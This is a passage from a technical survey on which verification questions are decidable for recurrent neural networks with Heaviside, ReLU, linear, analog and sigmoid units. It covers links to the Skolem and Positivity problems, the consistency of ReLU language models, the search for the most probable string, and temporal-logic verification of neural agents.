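The ReLU network needs two units for each Heaviside unit, and its weights grow as D increases. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks*, describe the same pair of ReLU units as an approximation to a Heaviside unit for real-valued inputs, and this approximation improves as the weights grow. They point out that Heaviside units cannot replace a ReLU unit in this way, because each outputs only one bit. Along any straight line of inputs, the output of a feed-forward Heaviside network with p units in its first hidden layer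 has at most p + 1 constant pieces, however many layers follow.

With real-valued inputs, there is no longer a gap between the arguments below the step and those above it. A finite ReLU network without loops computes a continuous function, so it cannot equal a step function everywhere. Larger weights make the slope between the step's two values steeper, but some arguments always fall on the slope.

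This can prevent a ReLU network from recognising the same language. If the parity network reads real numbers between 0 and 1 instead of letters, it accepts the sequences in which an odd number of readings are at least 1/2. Suppose a ReLU network accepts the same sequences, and consider sequences of two readings.

- If the first reading is 1, the network must accept exactly when the second is below 1/2.
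- If the first reading is 0, the network must accept exactly when the second is at least 1/2.

The output of a ReLU network is a continuous function of the second reading. Suppose the network accepts when its output is at least θ, or when it is exactly θ. If it accepts every second reading just below 1/2, then by continuity it also accepts 1/2, which violates the first condition. Suppose instead that it accepts when its output is above θ. If it accepts 1/2, it also accepts readings slightly below 1/2, which violates the second condition. Therefore no ReLU network recognises this language, although a Heaviside network with two units does.

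Continuity therefore limits what ReLU networks can do with real-valued inputs, but it does not make non-emptiness any easier to decide.

### Networks without a nonlinearity

If f is the identity, we can write down the hidden state after any word. Let u_k be the column of U for the letter k places before the end, so that u_0 belongs to the last letter. After T letters, the argument of the output function is

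v · h(T) + c = c + v W^T h(0) + Σ v W^k b + Σ v W^k u_k,

where both sums run from k = 0 to T - 1. Each letter adds an amount that depends only on the letter and its distance from the end. It does not matter what the other letters are, so we can find the largest output for words of length T by choosing the best letter at each position separately.

For example, a single unit could start at 0 and follow the rule h' = -h/2 + x, where each letter x is 0 or 1. A 1 k places before the end adds (-1/2)^k to the final value. For a given length, the value is therefore largest when the word has a 1 at every even distance from the end and a 0 at every odd distance. The words 1, 101 and 10101 give 1, 5/4 and 21/16, and as the pattern continues the values approach 4/3 without reaching it.

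With ReLU in place of the identity, the word 101 gives 1. The unit's value would be -1/2 after the second letter, but ReLU replaces this with 0, so the first letter no longer affects the result.

An identity network can also take real-valued vectors as input. If every input vector must lie in a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, then at each position some corner gives the largest contribution to the output. When we ask whether some output is at least 1/2, we can therefore treat the corners as a finite alphabet.

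The remaining question is about linear recurrence sequences, in which each term is a fixed linear combination of a fixed number of earlier terms. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each term is the sum of the previous two. The order of a sequence is the smallest number of earlier terms that suffices. For any matrix W and vectors v and u, the numbers v W^k u form a linear recurrence sequence as k increases.

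### The Skolem and Positivity problems

If the alphabet has only one letter, there is nothing to choose, and the numbers

s(T) = v · h(T) + c - 1/2

are themselves a linear recurrence sequence. Conversely, a network with d identity units can produce any sequence of order d by storing d consecutive terms and computing the next one at each step. Non-emptiness for these networks corresponds to two famous decision problems.

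The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given linear recurrence sequence contains a 0. This is equivalent to deciding whether an identity network over a one-letter alphabet outputs exactly 1/2 on some word. The Positivity problem is to decide whether every term of such a sequence is at least 0. For the sequence -s(T), the answer is no exactly when some word has an output above 1/2. To check for an output of at least 1/2, we instead test whether every term of -s(T) is strictly positive. For integers, this means that every term minus 1 is at least 0, and we can turn rational sequences into integer ones by multiplying the terms by powers of a common denominator.

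*On the Skolem problem*, a set of lecture slides, states both problems using the powers of one integer matrix M. The Skolem problem is whether the top-right entry of M^n is ever 0, and the Positivity problem is whether that entry is always at least 0. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) notes that the Skolem problem is also equivalent to deciding whether a simple program stops, where the program repeatedly applies a linear update to some integers until they fail a linear test.

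To see why these questions are hard, consider a network with two hidden units, p and q, that start at 1 and 0.

p' = 3p/5 - 4q/5

q' = 4p/5 + 3q/5

Each update rotates the point (p, q) around the origin by the same angle α, about 53.13 degrees. After T letters, p is the cosine of Tα. The first seven values are approximately 0.6, -0.28, -0.936, -0.843, -0.076, 0.752 and 0.978. The angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the point never returns to its starting position, but it comes arbitrarily close. Some word therefore brings p arbitrarily close to any given value between -1 and 1, but no nonempty word makes p exactly 1.

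A second unit r starts at 1 and follows the rule r' = r/4, and the output is ReLU(p + r - 1/2). The network accepts a word of T letters if cos(Tα) is at least 1 - 4^-T. The angle Tα must therefore be close to a whole number of full turns, with a permitted error that shrinks exponentially in T. Alan Baker's theorem on linear forms in logarithms shows that the actual distance shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/T, and gives that power explicitly. From some computable length onwards, no word can meet the condition, so an algorithm only has to check the shorter words.

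The proof that the Skolem problem is decidable up to order four relies mainly on Baker's theorem, according to lecture slides by Ouaknine (2024). The unresolved case at order five combines two independent rotations with a smaller term that does not rotate. In 2014, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell proved that Positivity is decidable up to order five. They also showed that an algorithm for order six would bring major progress in determining how well fractions can approximate certain numbers, which suggests that such an algorithm will be hard to find.

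A one-letter network with n identity units gives a sequence of order at most n + 1, because the constants act like one extra unit. The "equal" question is therefore decidable for up to three hidden units, and the "above" question for up to four. With five units, the "equal" question includes the open case of the Skolem problem.

An algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem problem. If u(n) is an integer linear recurrence sequence, then so is u(n)² - 1, which is never negative exactly when u(n) is never 0. Squaring increases the order considerably, but Ouaknine's slides give a reduction with a smaller increase, from the Skolem problem at order 5 to Positivity at order 10.

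Both problems were still open in late 2026. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (November 2026) describes the Skolem problem as unsolved after almost 90 years of work. The known results either restrict the sequences or depend on unproved conjectures.

One of these conditional results concerns large zeros. A sequence is non-degenerate if no ratio of two different roots of its characteristic polynomial is a root of unity, which excludes periodic patterns. Such a sequence has only finitely many zeros unless all its terms are 0, but the known proofs do not bound their positions. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Conjectural decidability of the Skolem Problem*, call a zero large if its position exceeds a double exponential of the size of the numbers that define the sequence. If there are no large zeros, we can decide the Skolem problem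 by checking every position up to that limit. The paper also gives a decidability result that assumes a form of Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gaps between consecutive primes.

A weaker question than non-emptiness is easier to answer. Ultimate Positivity is the problem of deciding whether all terms of a sequence are at least 0 from some point on. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) cites a proof by Ouaknine and Worrell that this is decidable for simple sequences, whose characteristic roots do not repeat. An algorithm can therefore determine whether the output of a one-letter identity network with a simple sequence eventually stays at or below 1/2. The algorithm does not find the length from which this holds, so it does not solve non-emptiness.

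### Several letters and real-valued controls

With several letters, the best achievable output is a sum of maxima, one for each position. These maxima need not form a linear recurrence sequence. For example, suppose the rotating network starts at (0, 0) and adds 1 to p whenever it reads the letter 1. A 1 that is k places before the end contributes cos(kα) to p, so the best word has a 1 wherever cos(kα) is positive. Neither these positions nor the steps by which the best output grows are periodic. Non-emptiness for identity networks with several letters is therefore at least as hard as Positivity and may be harder.

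An identity network is what control theorists call a linear time-invariant system. At each step, a matrix updates the state and a controller adds a vector from a permitted set. In the network, the letters are the controls. Fijalkow, Ouaknine and Pouly (2018) ask whether the controller can steer the system from one given state exactly to another in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. The answer depends on the permitted controls.

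| Permitted controls | Reaching a given state exactly |
|---|---|
| One affine subspace (such as a line or plane) | decidable |
| One affine subspace together with the origin | at least as hard as Skolem |
| A convex polytope | at least as hard as Positivity |
| A finite union of affine subspaces | undecidable |

For polytopes, Fijalkow and colleagues also give an algorithm that works under certain conditions on the eigenvalues of the matrix.

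The last row of the table shows that a question can be undecidable even without a nonlinear activation function. At each step, the controller can choose among several lines or planes, and this choice serves the same purpose as ReLU in other networks. The result concerns reaching an exact state with real-valued controls, so it does not settle whether an identity network over a finite alphabet can reach an output of 1/2.

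### Adding a few analog units to a Heaviside network

Real networks may combine different activation functions. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (Šíma, 2021) studies Heaviside networks with rational weights and a small number of saturated-linear units, called analog units. In some cases, adding one analog unit does not let the network recognise any more languages.

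The crucial number is the unit's self-loop weight, the weight with which its old value enters its new one. In an example from Šíma's 2019 paper, an analog unit starts at 0 and follows the rule

y' = y/3 + 2x/3,

where x is the current letter, 0 or 1. The word 1100 takes it through the values 2/3, 8/9, 8/27 and 8/81. Different words that begin with 1 give different values, so the unit remembers a great deal. But the binary units only test whether y is at least 1/2, which depends only on the last letter. Because of a delay of one letter, the network accepts exactly the words whose last letter but one is not a 1.

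Šíma proves that a network with one analog unit recognises a regular language whenever the self-loop weight is 1/n for an integer n above 1. Suppose that the unit follows the rule y' = σ(y/n + d), where d depends on the letter and the binary units. There are only finitely many possible values of d, and the binary units compare y with only finitely many numbers. Let D be a common denominator of all of these. For any whole number k from 1 to D,

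y' is at least k/D exactly when y is at least n(k/D - d),

and the number on the right is again a multiple of 1/D. If we know where y lies among the multiples of 1/D, we therefore also know where y' lies. A finite automaton can keep track of this position and of the binary units, so we can decide non-emptiness as usual.

An integer self-loop weight does not add anything either. If y starts at a multiple of 1/D, it stays a multiple of 1/D, so it can take only finitely many values.

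With a self-loop weight of 2/3, the position of y is no longer enough. Suppose the unit follows the rule y' = 2y/3 + x/3, starting at 0, and accepts a word if y ends below 1/2. After one more letter x, y is below a number t exactly when it was previously below (3t - x)/2. Tracing the threshold 1/2 back through the last letter gives 3/4 or 1/4, and tracing it back one letter further can give 5/8 or 3/8. The denominator doubles each time, so the thresholds never repeat, and we can always choose the letters so that they stay between 0 and 1. The possible values of y come arbitrarily close to every number in this interval, so any two of these thresholds give different answers for some beginning of a word. There are therefore infinitely many kinds of word endings, and a finite automaton can distinguish only finitely many, so the language is not regular. By a theorem of Šíma and Petr Savický, threshold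 languages of this type are either regular or not even context-free, so no automaton with a single stack can recognise this one.

However, one analog unit cannot recognise the language of words made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. In the 2021 paper, Šíma extends this result to every non-regular language that a deterministic automaton with one stack can recognise. Two analog units are enough to recognise all such languages, and three to simulate any Turing machine.

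| Analog units | Languages | Non-emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| None | the regular languages | decidable |
| One, with self-loop weight 1/n | the regular languages | decidable |
| One, with any rational self-loop weight | the regular languages and some that are not context-free | not settled by the classification |
| Two | at least those of deterministic one-stack automata | not settled by the classification |
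| Three | all that Turing machines recognise | undecidable |

The last row assumes the network may keep computing between letters. If it must read a letter every k updates, for some fixed k, networks with three units recognise fewer languages, but non-emptiness remains undecidable because the input can serve as a clock.

Šíma also proves that the languages of networks with one analog unit are context-sensitive if the number of updates per letter is limited. A machine with memory proportional to the length of the word can therefore recognise them. This does not imply that their non-emptiness is decidable, because the ReLU networks of Theorem 2 also have context-sensitive languages and their non-emptiness is undecidable. These networks make one update per letter, and the number of digits in their hidden values grows at most in proportion to the length of the word, so a computer can run them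 in memory proportional to that length.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and tanh are smooth and bounded, take infinitely many values, and are not linear on any interval. Therefore, neither the finite-range argument nor the construction based on a kink applies to them.

Sigmoid networks can still imitate finite automata, because they can store bits reliably. Take a single unit with the rule

h' = sigmoid(10h - 5).

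If h is at least 0.9, the new value is at least 0.98, and if h is at most 0.1, the new value is at most 0.02. The unit never holds exactly 0 or 1, but small errors shrink at every step. In a base-4 stack, errors instead grow with every pop, so replacing saturated-linear units with sigmoids would soon destroy the stack's contents.

Joe Kilian and Hava Siegelmann proved in 1996 that sigmoid networks can simulate any Turing machine. Determining whether such a network ever signals the end of its computation is therefore as hard as determining whether a program halts. Šíma notes that only part of the theory of saturated-linear networks carries over to more general activation functions.

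For these functions, even comparing the network's output on a given word with 1/2 can be a problem. A computer can calculate the output to any number of decimal places, but if it is exactly 1/2, no finite number of digits can rule out a value slightly above or below. For one-letter words, we can test whether the output equals 1/2 because e is transcendental. For longer words, the output contains exponentials inside other exponentials, and the known theorems no longer cover every case. We can still semi-decide whether some word has an output above 1/2 by testing more and more words at increasing precision. For "at least 1/2", this search could miss a word whose output is exactly 1/2.

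The same difficulty affects feed-forward networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that exact verification of these networks is equivalent to a question that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers in the language of addition, multiplication and order. He asked whether one still exists when statements may also contain the exponential function.

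One direction of the equivalence is straightforward. We can express y = sigmoid(x) as

y × (1 + e^x) = e^x,

and tanh in a similar way. A question about whether a network has an input and output with certain properties then becomes a statement in Tarski's language.

For the other direction, networks must be able to express exponentials and products. Isac and colleagues use sigmoid and tanh together with a further activation function, NLReLU, which is the logarithm of ReLU(x) + 1. For numbers r of at least 1, NLReLU(r - 1) is the logarithm of r. For r between 0 and 1, Bollig's version of the proof combines all three functions:

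ln r = sigmoid⁻¹(r) - 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r).

A verification question can fix a network's output and ask for the input, so it can use the inverse functions. The exponential function is the inverse of the logarithm, and a question that uses both can express the product of two positive numbers r and s as e^(ln r + ln s). Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that every statement in Tarski's language has an equivalent form that only asks whether certain numbers exist. Verification questions have this form.

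This proof requires all three functions. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify networks that use only sigmoids, but the proof does not show that an algorithm for verifying these networks would solve Tarski's problem.

The answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this conjecture rules out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved this conditional result in the 1990s, and *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof. It shows that, if the conjecture is true, every statement in Tarski's language can be proved or disproved from a particular set of axioms. A computer could then decide any statement by searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time.

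Unrolling a sigmoid RNN on words of one fixed length gives a feed-forward network, so if the conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide every question about the RNN on those words. The conjecture would not help with words of unlimited length, because Kilian and Siegelmann's simulation does not depend on it.

The feed-forward problem is also decidable when a small error is allowed. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a feed-forward network can reach a given output up to a fixed tolerance, for both ReLU and sigmoid units. For recurrent ReLU networks, non-emptiness remains undecidable even with a wide margin.

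## Equivalence, most probable strings and other verification questions

Besides checking whether a network accepts any word, engineers may want to check whether a compressed network accepts the same words as the original, or whether a network accepts only the words permitted by a given finite automaton. For Heaviside networks, an algorithm can answer both questions by searching a finite automaton. Short reductions from the halting problem show that both are undecidable for ReLU networks.

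### Questions about the accepted words

Let s be the halting unit of a ReLU network that simulates a program, which switches from 0 to 1 if the program halts. As before, with the output ReLU(s), the network accepts all words with at least some number T of letters if the program halts, and no words otherwise. The letters don't affect the simulation, so any alphabet works.

To show that equivalence is undecidable, we compare this network with one whose output is always 0. The two networks accept the same words exactly when the program never halts. A network is universal if it accepts every nonempty word. To show that universality is undecidable, we change the output to ReLU(1 - s). The network then accepts only the words with fewer than T letters if the program halts, and all words if it doesn't.

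If a regular language R leaves out only finitely many words, we can decide whether a network accepts only words in R by running it on each word left out. If R leaves out infinitely many words, some of them have at least T letters, however large T is, so the network with output ReLU(s) accepts only words in R exactly when the program never halts. A specification such as "never accept a word that contains 11" rules out infinitely many words, so no algorithm can check it for every ReLU network.

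It is also undecidable whether a network's language is regular. The introduction described a network for MAJORITY in which p counts the 1s and q counts the 0s. We run it next to the simulation and add two units:

m₁' = ReLU(p - q + 2x - 1)

m₂' = ReLU(p - q + 2x - 2)

The difference m₁ - m₂ is 1 if the word so far has more 1s than 0s, and 0 otherwise. With the output ReLU(m₁ - m₂ + s - 1), the network accepts nothing if the program never halts, and otherwise accepts the words of MAJORITY with at least T letters, a language that no finite automaton can recognise. A tool that extracts automata from trained networks therefore cannot always determine beforehand whether an exact automaton exists.

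Any question about what a ReLU network computes on a fixed finite set of words remains decidable, because an RNN always stops after the last letter. Programs in general may never stop, and Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial question about what they compute is undecidable.

Undecidable equivalence also limits what a learner can infer from examples. Suppose a learner sees every word of up to N letters, labelled "accepted" or "rejected", and must find a network that also classifies all longer words correctly. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) proves that we can compute a sufficient N from the size of the target exactly when equivalence is decidable. If we could compute N, we could decide equivalence by comparing two networks on all words of up to N letters, because no learner can distinguish networks that agree on all its examples. We therefore cannot compute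 such an N for ReLU networks. For finite automata with c states, 2c - 2 letters are enough, so 2^(n+1) letters are enough for a Heaviside network with n hidden units.

### Networks that assign probabilities to strings

Many recurrent networks predict text instead of accepting or rejecting it. At each step, such a language model computes a score for every letter and for a special end symbol. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The probability of a string, including the empty string, is the product of the probabilities of its letters and the final end symbol, each given the letters before it.

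*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies ReLU networks of this kind with one hidden layer and rational weights. In its simplest example, the only letter is *a*, which always has the same score as the end symbol. The string of n letters then has probability 2^-(n+1), and these probabilities add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

A language model is consistent if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. If the sum is smaller, sampling from the model has a positive probability of never ending. Researchers often compare language models by the probabilities they assign to real text, and the comparison is unfair if one of the models assigns some of its probability to infinite strings.

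Training does not guarantee consistency. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer ReLU network in which, after t letters, the letter a has score ReLU(t - 1) and the end symbol has score 0. If the training data consist of the single string a, the gradient of the training objective is 0 (with the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0), so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. But the score of a grows as the string gets longer, and with probability about 0.15 a sampled string never ends. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this can also happen with a single layer.

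Every language model with Heaviside units is consistent. Such a network has finitely many hidden states, and softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0, so the probability of ending at each step is at least some ε > 0. The probability that a string has more than n letters is then at most (1 - ε)^n, which tends to 0. The same argument shows that models with saturated-linear, sigmoid or tanh units are consistent, because bounded hidden values lead to bounded scores.

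### Consistency of ReLU models

With ReLU units, scores can grow without limit, and Chen and colleagues use this to prove that consistency is undecidable. They start from a ReLU network over the one-letter alphabet that simulates a Turing machine. Two of its units have a difference r that equals 1 at step T if the machine halts after T steps, and 0 at all other times. The construction adds three units that start at 0:

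u' = ReLU(u + r)

k' = ReLU(k + 1)

g' = ReLU(g + 3u)

After the machine halts, the unit u switches to 1 and stays at 1. The unit k counts the steps, and g starts to grow once u is 1. The letter a has the score k, and the end symbol has the score g - k. The network reads a start symbol before the first letter, so k is t + 1 after t letters.

| After t letters | Machine never halts | Machine halts after T steps |
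|---|---|---|
| Score of a | t + 1 | t + 1 |
| Score of the end symbol | -(t + 1) | -(t + 1) up to t = T, then 2t - 3T - 4 |
| Probability of ending | 1/(1 + e^(2t+2)) | the same up to t = T, then 1/(1 + e^(3T+5-t)) |
| Total probability of finite strings | about 0.14 | 1 |

If the machine never halts, the probability of ending is about 0.12 at the start, 0.018 after one letter and 0.0025 after two. It falls so quickly that the probabilities of all finite strings sum to less than half. If the machine halts, the score of the end symbol eventually grows twice as fast as the score of the letter a. The two scores are equal after 3T + 5 letters, after which the probability of ending approaches 1. The model is therefore consistent exactly when the machine halts.

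Consistency is harder to determine than non-emptiness. Consider a counter program that never halts and has a marked line and an extra counter w. The program adds 1 to w after each ordinary step, and whenever it reaches the marked line, it counts w down to 0 before continuing. In the network that simulates it, the symbol a has score w and the end symbol has score 0, so the probability of ending is 1/(1 + e^w). If the program reaches the marked line infinitely often, this probability returns to 1/2 infinitely often, and the model is consistent. Otherwise, w eventually only grows, the probabilities of ending have a finite sum, and the model is inconsistent.

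Such a program can run another program P on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and go to the marked line each time P halts. The model is then consistent exactly when P halts on every input. No machine can list all and only the programs that halt on every input, and the same is true of the remaining programs. So neither consistency nor inconsistency is semi-decidable, whereas non-emptiness is.

### Searching for the most probable string

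A translation system should output the most probable string under its model. The corresponding decision problem is whether any string has a probability above a given number c. This problem resembles non-emptiness, except that the network's output is a product that shrinks with every letter.

The network in the table above shows that this problem is undecidable for c = 0.12. A string's probability is at most the probability of ending after its last letter. If the machine never halts, no string therefore has a probability above 1/(1 + e²), which is slightly below 0.12. If the machine halts, a sampled string reaches length 3T + 5 with a probability just over 1/2, and then ends with probability 1/2. The string of 3T + 5 letters therefore has a probability of more than 0.25. (The published proof gives the length as 3T - 5, but its formula for the probability of ending leads to 3T + 5.)

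Since the probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, no more than eight strings can have a probability above 0.12. However, no algorithm can determine for every network whether any such string exists.

If we know that the model is consistent, the problem becomes decidable. We list the strings in order of length and add up their probabilities. If we find a string with a probability above c, the answer is yes. Once the sum exceeds 1 - c, less than c remains for all the other strings together, so none of them can have a probability above c and the answer is no. In a consistent model, the sum must eventually exceed 1 - c. In the inconsistent model above, the sum never rises above about 0.14, so it never reaches the required 0.88. We need a separate guarantee that the model is consistent, since no algorithm can check this for every network.

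Even for consistent models, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable string. When the machine in the construction halts, the model is consistent and its most probable string has more than T letters. A computable bound on this length would therefore make the halting problem decidable.

This is compatible with decidability because the algorithm is only guaranteed to halt on consistent networks, and we cannot tell which networks those are. If it halted on every network, we could run it on all networks of a given size and take the longest search as a bound. For any one consistent network, we can tell during the search when it is safe to stop.

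Bounded activation functions avoid this difficulty. Suppose there are m letters and all scores lie between -M and M. The probability of ending is then always at least

ε = e^(-2M) / (m + 1),

and a string of n letters has a probability of at most (1 - ε)^n. We can compute M from the weights, so we know in advance how long a string with a probability above c can be. The problem is therefore decidable for saturated-linear networks, although non-emptiness for their threshold languages is not.

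### Strings of limited length

In practice, we might only consider strings whose length is at most some polynomial in the size of the network. For consistent models, Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether any of these strings has a probability above c is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because we can check a proposed string by running the network on it.

To prove that the problem is NP-hard, they start from k linear inequalities with integer coefficients in n variables, each of which is 0 or 1. It is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the inequalities. The network reads the values as a string of n bits and stores them. It writes each inequality as S ≤ B, where S is a weighted sum of the bits, and computes

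ReLU(B - S + 1) - ReLU(B - S).

Since S and B are integers, this is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. While the network reads the bits, it assigns a probability of almost 1/2 to each of 0 and 1, and a tiny constant probability to ending. After the last bit, it sets the probability of ending to (d + 1)/(k + 2), where d is the number of inequalities that hold. If the string continues, the probability of ending returns to the tiny constant, so the model is consistent.

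For example, the inequalities x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 both hold for the strings 01 and 10, which each have a probability of about 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Only one inequality holds for 00 and for 11, which each have a probability of about 1/4 × 2/4 = 1/8. If c lies between 1/8 and 3/16, a string with a probability above c exists exactly when the inequalities have a solution.

The reduction also shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the best probability to within an arbitrarily small percentage. Chen and colleagues see this as some justification for heuristics such as beam search, which keeps only a few promising prefixes at each step.

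A shortest-path algorithm finds the most probable string of a deterministic probabilistic automaton in polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete for nondeterministic automata, where several paths can contribute to the probability of the same string. In an RNN, each string follows only one path, but the number of hidden states can be exponential in the number of units. Heaviside units do not make the problem easy, since a single unit H(B - S) can check an inequality.

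### Comparing language models

Two language models are equivalent if they give every string the same probability. For Heaviside networks, we can decide equivalence by running both models side by side and comparing their next-symbol probabilities in every reachable pair of hidden states. These probabilities are equal exactly when the two models' scores differ by the same constant for every symbol, so we only have to compare rational numbers.

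For ReLU networks, Chen and colleagues prove that equivalence is undecidable using a model with a one-letter alphabet. The letter a always has score 0, and the end symbol has score r. If the simulated machine never halts, the probability of ending is 1/2 at every step. If it halts after T steps, this probability rises to e/(1 + e), about 0.73, at step T. The model is therefore equivalent to the model that always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol exactly when the machine never halts.

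A language model has an equivalent without hidden units exactly when its predictions are constant. Therefore no algorithm can decide whether a ReLU language model has an equivalent with at most a given number of hidden units. This minimisation problem is decidable for Heaviside networks, because a given number of binary units allows only finitely many update rules, and finding suitable output weights for each rule means solving a system of linear equations.

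Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that equivalence between a network and a probabilistic automaton that generates strings is undecidable. This holds even if the automaton has a single state, in which it either ends the string or produces another a, each with probability 1/2. It follows that no algorithm can compute the distance between a ReLU language model and an automaton, however it is measured, because the distance is 0 exactly when the two are equivalent.

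They also ask whether a finite automaton accepts any string whose probability under the network is at least a given threshold. This is undecidable too, because if the automaton accepts every string, the question becomes whether any string is that probable. Their paper and Marzouk's master's thesis with the same results, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), both use powers of 2 instead of e in the softmax to avoid technical complications. With integer scores, all probabilities are then rational.

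For consistent models, Marzouk and de la Higuera show how to decide whether the Chebyshev distance between two models is above c. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the models assign to the same string. We list strings until their total probability is above 1 - c under both models. Every other string then has a probability below c under both models, so its two probabilities differ by less than c and we only need to check the listed strings. Repeating this for different values of c gives the distance to any precision.

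The result holds for any computable activation function that maps rational numbers to rational numbers, as the paper's definition requires. This includes ReLU and the Heaviside function but excludes the sigmoid and tanh. The paper leaves open whether exact equivalence is also undecidable for those two functions.

Exact equivalence is undecidable even for consistent models. In the model with scores 0 and r, the probability of ending is always at least 1/2, so the model is consistent whether or not the machine halts. We can therefore compute its distance from the constant model to any desired precision, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether that distance is exactly 0.

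Limiting string length makes these comparisons decidable, though they may still take very long. If the limit m is written in binary, deciding whether a ReLU model agrees with the one-state automaton on all strings of up to m letters is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. For consistent models, deciding whether the Chebyshev distance on strings of limited length is above c is NP-hard.

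In the proof of this last result, the network has no useful memory and gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The difficulty comes from a logical formula encoded in the automaton. The automaton chooses one of the formula's clauses at random and checks whether the string, read as a list of truth values, satisfies it. At the critical length, the difference between the two models is proportional to the number of satisfied clauses. Because the network is so simple, the result also applies to networks with fixed-precision arithmetic and to more elaborate designs such as LSTMs, which control their memory with gates.

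### Requirements over time

A neural agent repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action, which changes the environment. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study systems of one or more such agents with hidden states in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. Linear inequalities define how the environment can change and what the agents compute, as they do for ReLU networks. The requirements are formulas of linear temporal logic, which combines inequalities about the environment's state with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until".

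If a formula uses "next" as its only temporal operator, it concerns a fixed number of steps, so checking it is decidable. Each step adds a fixed number of linear inequalities and yes-or-no variables, which indicate, for instance, whether a ReLU is active. An algorithm can then check whether any combination of values violates the formula.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable for formulas with "always" or "eventually". Their short proof relies on Chen and colleagues' theorem about the most probable string, which concerns products of softmax probabilities. A more direct argument uses a counter network as the agent, with the value of its halting unit as the action, and an environment that stores the last action. The stored value eventually exceeds 1/2 exactly when the program halts.

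Some requirements are even harder to check, such as "the controller always eventually returns to its base", which means that it returns infinitely often. A counter network can signal each visit to a marked program line, so checking this requirement is at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. Neither the set of systems that meet it nor the set of systems that violate it is semi-decidable.

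Verification can be undecidable even when the agent has no memory of its own. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues consider agents that are feed-forward ReLU networks and choose each action from the environment's current state alone. They state that it is undecidable whether such a system eventually reaches a given condition, even if the environment is deterministic. Their proof sketch encodes a Turing machine's tape in two numbers in the environment's state.

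Hosseini and colleagues found an error in the proof in the journal version, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*. The proof builds a step function from ReLUs, which is impossible because ReLU is continuous.

The theorem is still correct, since the base-4 code for stacks needs no step function. We can also avoid stacks by using a counter network over a one-letter alphabet, because one update of such a network is a single-layer feed-forward ReLU network. If the environment's state holds the counters and line units, and the agent's action replaces that state at every step, the system simulates the program exactly.

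Akintunde and colleagues point out that the environment can also carry out the whole simulation while the agent does nothing. Replacing a ReLU agent with a Heaviside agent therefore does not alone make verification decidable, because the environment may still have infinitely many states. In the following table, the rows on temporal requirements cover networks that read letters from a finite alphabet and have no such environment.

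| Question | Heaviside | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network accept any word? | decidable | undecidable |
| Does it accept every nonempty word? | decidable | undecidable |
| Does it accept only words from a given regular language? | decidable | undecidable |
| Do two networks accept the same words? | decidable | undecidable |
| Is the accepted language regular? | always yes | undecidable |
| Is a language model consistent? | always yes | undecidable |
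| Does any string have a probability above c? | decidable | undecidable, but decidable for consistent models |
| Are two language models equivalent? | decidable | undecidable, even for consistent models |
| Is the Chebyshev distance between two consistent models above c? | decidable | decidable |
| Is there an equivalent language model with at most n hidden units? | decidable | undecidable |
| Does the network meet a temporal requirement about a fixed number of steps? | decidable | decidable |
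| Does it meet a temporal requirement without a time limit? | decidable | undecidable |

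## Restrictions that make ReLU networks decidable

The undecidability proofs for ReLU networks need words of unlimited length and numbers with unlimited digits. Limiting either one makes non-emptiness decidable. Deployed systems often have both limits, since a language model has a maximum input length and a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. We can instead restrict the network's behaviour by requiring that its outputs stay away from the threshold and that old inputs lose their influence.

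### Words of limited length

Suppose that we only care about words of at most T letters. Over a finite alphabet we could run the network on each word, but real-valued inputs allow infinitely many sequences even of length 1. Unrolling the network works in both cases. We copy the hidden layer for each step and connect each copy to the next one where the RNN would have a loop. The result is a feed-forward network that takes all the inputs at once. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling a network with n memory units for t steps adds (t - 1) × n nodes. For 12 units and words of 100 letters, that makes 1,188 new nodes.

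A formula of linear real arithmetic can describe the unrolled network. It has a variable for every input and for every unit at every step. If z is the argument of a ReLU unit and y is its value, the formula requires that

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0).

The formula also requires the output to be at least 1/2, and it is true exactly when some values of the variables meet all these conditions. We write one such formula for each length up to T. Bollig decides these formulas by representing real numbers as infinite words of digits and using Büchi automata, which read such words and were also used to check requirements over time.

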